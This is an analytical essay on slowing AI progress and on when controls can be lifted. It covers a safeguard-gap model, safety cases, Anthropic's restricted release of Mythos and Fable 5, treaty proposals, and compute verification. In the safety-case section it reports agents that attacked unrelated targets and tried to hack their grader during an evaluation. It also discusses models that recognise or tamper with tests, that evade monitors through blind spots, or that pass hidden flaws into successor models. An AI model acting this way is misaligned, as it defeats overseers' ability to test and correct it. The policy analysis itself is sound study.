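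If better models are doubling the speed of research every six months, a company using models 60 days behind the newest would work at about 80% of the speed it could otherwise have reached, and one using models 14 days behind would work at about 95%. Each subsequent model and the gains from using it would then arrive a little later, so the total delay can exceed the wait itself.

The pretraining delay gains even less time because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its researchers can presumably use whatever they discover before January in the postponed run, so progress still accumulates on a small scale. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) also wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

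Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That measures how much the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, though, and a company can accept a large setback for a small reduction in risk. The benefit depends more on the work done during the delay. If the 100 staff stayed in their new roles for only six weeks, they would contribute between 11 and 12 person-years of work to the safety projects, and the model would start training under better security. An estimate of how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities omits these benefits.

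The mathematician Olle Häggström is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will be unable to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He intends this estimate to be generous, since it assumes that all progress stops during each wait and that nothing accumulates. The modelled delays of four or five weeks suggest that it is too generous.

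He objects even more to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Amodei replies to this kind of criticism that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So the two disagree mainly about how likely disaster is and whether another developer would take Anthropic's place, and less about the value of 84 days.

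Lifland welcomes the waiting period as practice, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, it would probably also require an international agreement. The group's stronger proposal is a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a rapid acceleration by about a year. They consider this insufficient by itself and say that governments should use the year to set up a more durable system.

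In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a wait to do more in the long run. Ideally, they would combine the two. They also describe a freeze, which bars companies from using any model above a set capability level for AI research. Unlike a wait, a freeze does not end automatically for any model.

### Flattening the curve

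*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares slowing AI progress to "flattening the curve" early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many governments tried to spread infections over a longer period so that hospitals would not run out of beds. The comparison is helpful, but slowing an epidemic has a benefit that slowing AI lacks.

In the earlier example of a disease with an R0 of 2.5, an unchecked wave infects 89% of people, with 23% infected at the peak. If people reduce their contacts by about 39% until the wave is over, it infects only 60%, and the peak falls to 7%. The 40% who escaped are then too few to sustain a new wave, so everyone can return to normal. Fewer people fall ill, and a larger share of them get a hospital bed, even if nobody uses the extra months to develop a treatment.

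If a government halves the speed of AI progress and nobody uses the time, AI systems reach the same level later and meet the same defences. Any harm comes later, and Häggström's 84 days measure that delay, but the harm is no less likely. It could even become more likely, because slower progress means longer exposure to the dangers at each level of capability, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

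Gan models an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving some of the customers' share to early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without delaying any capability. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point, so nearly all the benefit in this model comes from the safety work. The percentages depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be. The model also limits how long a regulator may hold back any capability, so it does not test a pause lasting many years.

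Leicht's comparison works better for defenders who, like hospitals, can handle only so much at once. Suppose each new generation of models exposes 6,000 security flaws and defenders can repair 1,000 a month. The backlog grows by 3,000 with each generation if one arrives every three months, but defenders can clear it before the next if one arrives every six months. The slower pace helps only because the defenders keep working. Leicht's own examples are of this kind. They include security teams still dealing with Mythos when an openly available equivalent appears, and legislators who need longer to pass a bill than companies need to produce a new model.

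### The fear that a pause would never end

Leicht favours adjusting the speed of AI progress over a complete pause, which he calls a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. Others, such as wolajacy, who worries about lost investment, fear that it would not resume at all. Accumulation could also keep a pause in place, since the longer it lasts, the larger the jump officials would expect on lifting it, and the more reluctant they might be to lift it.

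Katja Grace compares people with this fear to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks they assume that people today are far more able to act than their successors will be. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

Her strongest point is that later generations could end a pause that had gone on too long but could not undo a catastrophe. They would still have to decide to end it, though, and the American terrorism alert stayed at yellow or above for nine years even though everyone knew it could be lowered to green. It lasted partly because it was so small a burden. The restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic were a heavy burden, and many governments lifted them well before WHO withdrew its warning. A pause in AI development would be more like those restrictions, and wealthy companies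 would press for its end from the start. An acceleration warning could easily last too long, but a burdensome control seems at least as likely to end too early.

A company can also build an end into its own pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a leading laboratory stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to follow. The laboratory would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and Irving admits that companies do not usually act on such evidence. This condition also depends on what rivals do and not on the danger. If nobody followed, the laboratory would resume training with the hazard no smaller than before, and only the work its staff had done during the pause would make the next model safer.

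## Lifting controls when safeguards have matured

If work done during a pause makes the next model safer, a government could tie the end of its control to that work. It would lift the control once safeguards were adequate for the capability that lifting it would release, however high that capability was. Nothing about AI itself would have to decline first. A town uses the same reasoning when it reopens a beach after roping off a sheltered stretch and posting more lifeguards, and WHO relied largely on this reasoning when it ended the COVID-19 emergency.

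The safeguards have to be adequate for the systems that companies would build or use after the control is lifted, which may be far more capable than those in use before. Judging whether safeguards are adequate also requires stating how much risk is acceptable, because no safeguard removes all of it. Engineers can estimate whether a system meets that level, but choosing the level is a political decision about how much danger to accept for the benefits of AI.

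### The safeguard gap

Suppose officials could measure capability and safeguards in the same units, so that 50 units of safeguards are just enough to make 50 units of capability acceptably safe. The safeguard gap, G, is the amount by which capability exceeds safeguards. If safeguards gain s units a month and capability gains c, the gap closes after

T = G/(s − c)

months, provided that s is larger than c.

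Suppose AI capability is 12 units ahead of safeguards, and safeguards improve by 1 unit a month. Without a control, capability grows by 1.5 units a month, so the gap widens and safeguards never catch up. If a control holds capability growth to 0.5 units a month, the gap closes after 24 months. Over those months capability rises by 12 units and safeguards by 24, so AI is more capable when the control ends than when it began.

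| Growth in capability per month | Months until the gap closes | Rise in capability by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | None |
| 0.5 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 108 |
| 1 or more | Never | No limit |

Small leaks in a control can therefore greatly prolong it. Suppose the control limits growth in the capability in use to 0.5 units a month, but unused chips and algorithms add another 0.3 units a month that companies could exploit as soon as the control ended. The capability that lifting the control would release then grows by 0.8 units a month, and the control ends after five years instead of two.

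The gap can also reopen. If the government lifts the control after 24 months and capability growth returns to 1.5 units a month, safeguards immediately start falling behind again. The government could instead wait another year, until safeguards were 6 units ahead, but that lead would last only a year after the control ended. If the government kept alternating this way, capability would grow by an average of 1 unit a month, the same rate as safeguards. A control on the speed of AI research can end for good only if safeguards begin to improve as fast as unrestrained AI capability, or if capability growth slows by itself.

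A control on the release of one model is easier to end. That model's capability is fixed, so c is zero and the safeguards have to catch up only once.

### What the model hides

The main difficulty is that safeguards have no agreed unit of measurement. During its six-week pretraining delay, Anthropic is fixing security flaws, setting up highly restricted computing clusters, cleaning its training data and replacing outside software with its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report. The company can count the flaws it fixes, but it has no accepted way to estimate how much those fixes lower the chance that somebody steals the model, let alone to add that to the benefit of cleaner data.

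One safeguard often can't make up for another, either. Even excellent misuse filters don't help once a thief has the weights and can remove the filters. A more realistic version of the model would have a separate gap for each way that AI could cause harm. If the gap were 4 units for misuse filters, 12 for monitoring and 20 for the security of weights, the gaps would close after 8, 24 and 40 months at the growth rates of 1 and 0.5. A government that relied on the average gap would lift the control after 24 months, which is 16 months too early.

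The time needed to close the gap is also very sensitive to s, the rate at which safeguards improve. With capability growth held to 0.5 a month, a gap of 12 closes in about 13 months if safeguards gain 1.4 a month, but takes ten years if they gain 0.6. Nobody can estimate s precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the model can't be used to set dates. Safeguards can also get worse suddenly, for example when someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's protections.

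Perhaps the most awkward omission is that s may depend on c. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong. AI systems can also do some of the research, as Anthropic's agents did when they outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem.

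A complete halt could therefore stall safety research. Suppose capability stays fixed and researchers have less and less to learn from the existing models, so that each month's gain in safeguards is 10% smaller than the last. If the first month's gain is 1 unit, the total will never exceed 10 units, and a gap of 12 will never close. The government might have to permit a somewhat more capable model, perhaps for safety research alone, before it could lift the control.

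Faster progress isn't necessarily safer, because extra capability narrows the gap between capabilities and safeguards only if each unit of it produces more than one unit of safeguards. That depends on how people use the new models. A company that uses most of them to build better models probably won't produce enough safeguards.

Carlsmith names three "security factors" in developing advanced AI:

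- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given development involves.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

In the model, safety progress determines s, restraint determines c, and officials use risk evaluation to measure the gap. Restraint only postpones the danger unless safety research advances in the meantime, and without restraint that research may come too late for the model it was needed for. Without risk evaluation, nobody can tell when to begin restraint or when to end it. Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the safety research because human researchers are too few and too slow, but points out that the amount of time the AI had would still matter.

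### A safety case as the test

Regulators of other dangerous industries judge safety without a single unit of measurement by asking for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

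If a government used a safety case as the exit criterion for a control, the control would stay in force until a developer's case convinced an assessor. A quiet period would not be enough by itself, because the developer would have to explain why the quiet should continue after the control was lifted.

Such a case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. To show that criminals could not use a model for serious cyberattacks, a developer might try to establish that its filters recognise dangerous requests, that attackers cannot quickly get round the filters, that the company notices those who try, and that nobody can steal the weights. The broad claim fails if any of the smaller ones does. This makes the test more accurate than counting months but harder to check, which is why Finke graded preparedness high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability.

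*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an exit of this kind. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers hear about the result and pause related work. They analyse the new capabilities, put precautions in place, and resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. The scheme works only if someone can set those thresholds well.

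### What the case must show for AI that does AI research

The simplest safety case for a weak model is that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A developer can't easily use this argument for a model that does AI research, since the model's skill at that work is the reason for the control. The developer has to show instead either that the model would not misbehave or that people would stop it if it did.

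Evidence that an AI model would not misbehave comes mainly from tests of its behaviour. Anthropic, for example, reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier and less capable model. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or it may interfere with the test. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei recounts that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. A convincing safety case would need evidence that the model could not tamper with its tests, and preferably evidence from its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

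To show that people would stop the model, a developer can have a copy of it attempt sabotage and count how often the monitoring system notices. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of attempts. If the model makes 100 attempts and the developer only blocks the ones it catches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the developer shuts the model down after the first attempt it catches, sabotage succeeds only if the first attempt slips through, and the chance falls to 1%. So the developer needs evidence that it would actually shut the model down, as well as evidence about the monitor, because a developer that depends on a model for most of its research will be reluctant to switch it off. Both figures assume that the monitor misses attempts at random, but a model that found a blind spot could use it every time.

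The case must also cover what the research produces. An AI researcher's main product is another model, and a flaw or hidden aim in the researcher could pass into that model through training data, code or grading rules. People would have to be able to check all three, and at Anthropic they already cannot review code as fast as AI writes it. The company's automated reviewer missed about two thirds of the bugs in its retrospective test, so it is much too weak to support a claim that no sabotage has reached the next model.

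Finally, a case goes out of date. An argument about one model is weak evidence about a successor that is better at evading monitors, and faster research brings the successor sooner. If auditors need three months to assess a case and a company produces a substantially better model every two months, their approvals will always concern a model that the company has already replaced. Auditors could instead specify the highest capability an approval covers and have it lapse when a new model exceeds that level. The company would then have to wait for the auditors.

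### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has already ended one research pause by replacing it with case-by-case review. In October 2014, after accidents involving anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new gain-of-function research that might make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause initially affected about 20 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted roughly half of them.

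Officials said the pause would last until the government had adopted a new policy. Contractors then studied the risks and benefits. They could compare the risks of different experiments, but they struggled to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic, partly because laboratories had little data on human error. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department published a framework for reviewing proposed research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. A project had to meet eight criteria, including that its benefits justified the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory had shown it could do the work safely.

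The viruses were no less dangerous in 2017 than in 2014, and nobody had shown that laboratories had become much safer. The recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s is a better example of scientists changing their view of a threat. The government met its exit criterion by creating a review process, which resembled a safety case because researchers had to justify each project. But this also shows that a government can meet such a criterion by writing a procedure instead of improving a safeguard.

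Funding agencies decided which projects to refer to the department, and congressional auditors found in 2023 that the framework gave the agencies no clear standard for deciding. The department reviewed only a handful of projects. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding again for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

Such reviews would be harder to carry out for AI. The virus pause covered a few discrete experiments that the government funded, so the government could enforce its decisions by withholding money. AI companies pay for their own research, and their AI systems can run experiments continuously.

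### Claude Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest AI has come to a complete example of this kind of exit. The company first had models of this class in February 2026, according to a post by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In April, Anthropic announced in the model's system card, a document describing its tests, that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair security flaws.

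Anthropic also stated an exit criterion at the outset, saying it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June, it judged that its safeguards met this standard and released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

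The main safeguard was a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic published evidence of several kinds:

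- In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.
- An outside partner sent harmful single requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.
- A public competition with rewards for finding flaws produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across many kinds of request, in over 1,000 hours of testing.
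- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

The 1,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence than they sound. If each hour had the same chance of success, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about one per 330 hours. Ten attackers working eight hours a day would reach 330 hours in just over four days. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. To help with this, it started keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days. The safety case therefore depends on the company's monitoring after release as well as its earlier tests.

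With this release, Anthropic let the public use the model for most purposes but kept its most dangerous abilities for vetted users, who received the same underlying model, called Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. This approach works against misuse because a filter can separate most dangerous requests from harmless ones. It would work less well for a limit on AI research, because the developer is the user and wants the model to do that research.

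Although Anthropic had declared its own criterion met, the US government imposed a new control. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 26 June, the government allowed selected government organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in negotiations and Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Four days later, the department lifted the controls completely. The controls had lasted less than a month and ended through negotiation. Lutnick's reasons concerned cooperation and future standards, much as the gain-of-function pause ended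 with a procedure.

Amodei told critics that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding the models back until June. By October, according to Constantin, Anthropic was reporting that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A single model is easy to safeguard because it is a fixed target, but filters on Fable 5 offer no protection against a rival model without them. The months of restricted access still gave defenders time to repair software.

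### The pause on new releases

The gap soon reopened at Anthropic. In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he wrote were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This pause is separate from the pretraining delay and has no end date. Anthropic considered its classifiers robust enough in June, but within six months they were inadequate for its newer models, as the gap model predicts when capability grows faster than safeguards.

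The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That limit is more relevant to AI acceleration than a release pause, because a model can speed up research inside a laboratory without reaching the public. A release pause alone might slightly increase acceleration if it freed computing power that would otherwise have served customers.

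Both restrictions end when Anthropic decides that its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders could check that decision only if they knew the required standard and could see the test results. The company has a strong commercial reason to conclude that it has met the standard, although its decision to impose the pause suggests that it does not always act on that reason.

### Prohibitions that end with proof of safety

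In October 2025, signatories of a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

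The first condition uses expert agreement in place of the missing unit. No single company could declare it met, which is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangements. But the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which fields they should come from. The scientists would also have to agree about a system that nobody had yet built.

Even if every expert considered a superintelligence safe, the public might reject it because they did not want to depend on it or lose their jobs to it. The prohibition would then outlast the danger that scientists had been asked to assess. There is a good case for seeking public consent to a technology that would affect everyone, but a government that kept a control for this reason would be justifying it by democratic legitimacy rather than risk.

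Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed without catastrophic risks, which might take decades. The treaty would limit the total number of calculations, measured in FLOP, that a developer could use to train a model:

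| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model of January 2025, so the limit would forbid new training runs on a scale several developers have already passed. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI systems.

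In the gap model's terms, MIRI's researchers think G is very large and want to hold c close to zero. The coalition could change the training limits after the treaty took effect, so it could in principle lift them in stages as safety research advanced, but it would need a way to recognise success. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, now knows how to align advanced AI with human values. On that view, an assessor could not responsibly approve a safety case for superintelligence today, and the treaty would have to last at least until somebody learned what a good safety case looked like.

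The halt might also deprive safety researchers of the more capable systems they need to study. MIRI reasonably replies that building those systems to learn from them is the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. But if alignment research could not advance further on existing models, the safeguard criterion would never be met, and the coalition would have to choose between a permanent prohibition and a risky step.

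### The dispute over pacing by safety case

Amodei wants to write a milder version of the criterion into American law. The law would let a government agency stop a company from training or deploying a model above a set capability level "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Slashdot. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, and licensed outsiders would test it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had already defined pacing as making companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had.

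He prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for building safer technology, according to CyberScoop. Under a fixed waiting period, a company that does excellent safety work waits as long as one that does none. If a control ends only when safeguards are adequate, safety work becomes the fastest way to resume training. Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, quoted in a critical article from the Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026), that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

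The AI Futures Project disagrees about the method. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a system in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control.

One objection is that this system acts too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects. In the gap model, if capability is rising by 1.5 units a month and a halt takes four months to enforce, capability rises by 6 more units after the auditors raise the alarm. They would therefore have to raise it while the AI they were auditing still looked fairly safe.

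Companies can also cause harm without releasing a dangerous model. Spies could steal a company's algorithms before it had built anything dangerous, and assessing only deployments would miss this risk. Other companies and countries have more reason to believe a costly pause today than a promise to pause later. If releasing a model or running a revealing test could lead to a halt, companies may do less of both, and the public would then know less about what AI can do.

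Westover's second main objection is that there is no mature science of risk assessment. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous projects. They could also favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, or prolong a pause so much that an adversary built powerful AI first.

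The braking objection is much stronger against safety cases as a trigger than as an exit criterion. Once a government has halted development, it no longer matters whether it could have stopped in time. Westover's plan begins with immediate limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it. Its preferred next step is an international ban that lasts until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. That is also a safeguard criterion, though a stricter one than Amodei's. The two sides disagree mainly about what companies may do before anyone has met such a criterion.

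The objection about risk assessment applies fully to decisions to lift controls, because an auditor who is wrongly convinced will lift a control too early. It also applies to Westover's plan, since somebody would have to judge when the new science was mature enough to end the ban. Lifland shares Westover's doubts but still thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models. He considers contested judgements unavoidable and thinks it would be worse to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

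The deeper disagreement is perhaps over how much time safeguards need. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland estimated that making that risk very small would take many years. If capabilities stopped advancing and safeguards gained 1 unit a month, a gap of 12 units would close in a year and a gap of 120 in a decade. A domestic slowdown might last long enough to close the first gap but not the second.

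A government could test its auditors before relying on them. One team could train some models with hidden flaws, mix them with sound ones, and see which the auditors approved. If the auditors approved many of the flawed models, the government would have reason to keep its controls in place, however persuasive a company's safety case seemed. A good score would be less conclusive, since the team can plant only the flaws it has thought of.

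## Lifting or replacing controls through verification

Auditors who cannot yet judge whether a model is safe may still be able to confirm how many chips its developer used, or that the developer has stopped training new models. This can give a government a reason to lift a control even without evidence that the model is safe. If the government banned all training only because it could not tell who was obeying a narrower limit, it can switch to that limit once auditors can check compliance.

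*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) explains that because the technical tools are not ready, a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on to answer customers' questions while inspectors confirmed that nobody was using them to train new models. The ban on training would remain, but it would cost much less.

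A model does not become safer when an inspector confirms a fact about it. Each fact could help a government relax a particular control, and each leaves some danger in place:

| Fact that outsiders confirm | Control it could replace | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A ban on running large numbers of chips | Their owners may use them for forbidden work |
| How much computing power goes into making AI more capable | A halt to all AI research | The permitted share may still produce a dangerous model |
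| Whether safeguards run as the developer describes | A ban on using a model inside the company | The safeguards may be too weak |
| Whether staff understand the research that AI does | A ban on projects led by AI | Staff may understand a project and misjudge its risk |

A safety case needs facts like these, since it can't rely on monitoring that the company leaves off. It also needs evidence that the monitoring works.

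### From a halt to a narrower limit

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how a government could replace a halt in stages. Companies would first stop improving their frontier models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power for external inference, or running existing models for customers. This would be a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are ready.

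The government could then require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would adjust these minimums based on measurements of AI capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Auditors would then not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from secretly improving its models through research that its rivals can read. Alternatively, the government could let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

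The last stage would replace these rules with a limit on risk, which outside assessors would estimate. In one example from the proposal, a company must keep the existential risk it causes below 1% per month. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Enforcing the limit would also require the safety judgements that auditors cannot yet make reliably. Lifland and colleagues consider this system ideal if officials run it well, but warn that its subjectivity makes it more vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

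At each stage, companies get more freedom because somebody can check compliance with a more precise rule, so AI capability doesn't have to fall for controls to loosen. But the rules never disappear, and the proposal's final stage is a permanent system of assessment.

### Disclosing how companies use computing power

The AI Futures Project's most detailed proposal for checking such rules is a system of "verified compute allocation disclosures". As Larsen and Dean describe it, the system has four steps:

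1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For research, it also records the code and data, and any AI agents involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. People and AI systems share the sorting.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
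4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Work counts as capabilities work if it makes AI any more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, the experiments that support it, and the AI agents that help with either. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

Their example shows how a company might divide its computing power before and after a limit:

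| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of this company's computing power that advances capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose would cut the original 66% by more than three quarters.

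IFP, an American think tank, proposes a similar reallocation only if automated research passes a risk threshold. If the threshold measured how much of that research a company did, complying would bring the company back below it. That drop would not show that the rule was no longer needed, just as an epidemic fading because people stay at home does not show that it is safe to go out.

A company could cheat on its disclosures by using chips that the auditor doesn't know about or by mislabelling the work it does on the chips the auditor does know about. To discourage mislabelling, each disclosure would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the computing power in that category went to capabilities, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time, though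 someone would still have to recognise it from its description. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%, but repeated samples would make a long deception risky.

Larsen and Dean concede that companies determined to evade a slowdown could defeat the basic method. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap. The method would then be accurate enough to show that a company had roughly halved its capabilities research, but not to enforce small changes in the limit.

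They want false disclosures to carry legal liability, as false financial statements do. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide a project from them. But a chief executive who might be liable for a false figure would have a strong reason to check it.

The system would be useful even if the government never capped computing power. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit short of switching off the chips depends on it, because companies could break the limit on chips that nobody monitors. To enforce a waiting period, for example, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was using the restricted model. They would also have to check that the company's researchers were not using it through the public service, or using a rival's model instead.

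### Checking a chip from outside

Company logs are less useful between rival countries, because an inspector may not trust the software that produces them. Electrical measurements are harder to fake. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a coil around a power cable to record the current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours. The chip was sometimes idle, sometimes running a model and sometimes training one.

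Kimpson treated training as forbidden and fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When hidden training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, usually within seconds.

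The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with one on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but inspectors would probably need to ignore brief alarms or look for patterns across many chips.

The initial recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the detector may classify training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, though machines could do the later monitoring.

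### Counting chips under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies verification to relations between the United States and China. It recommends a policy called Plan A and describes a scenario that might follow. In the scenario, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and postpone superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

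*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes how verification would work. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide, and look for the rest through chip companies' sales records. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites where each country can inspect the other's work.

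The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. They report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years to prepare.

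Smuggling casts doubt on the 98.5% estimate. Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Remotely used chips are less of a problem for a chip count, because they may be in an ordinary data centre in another country. Smugglers, however, deliberately break the trail of sales records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Inspectors might still find many of these chips through their electricity use.

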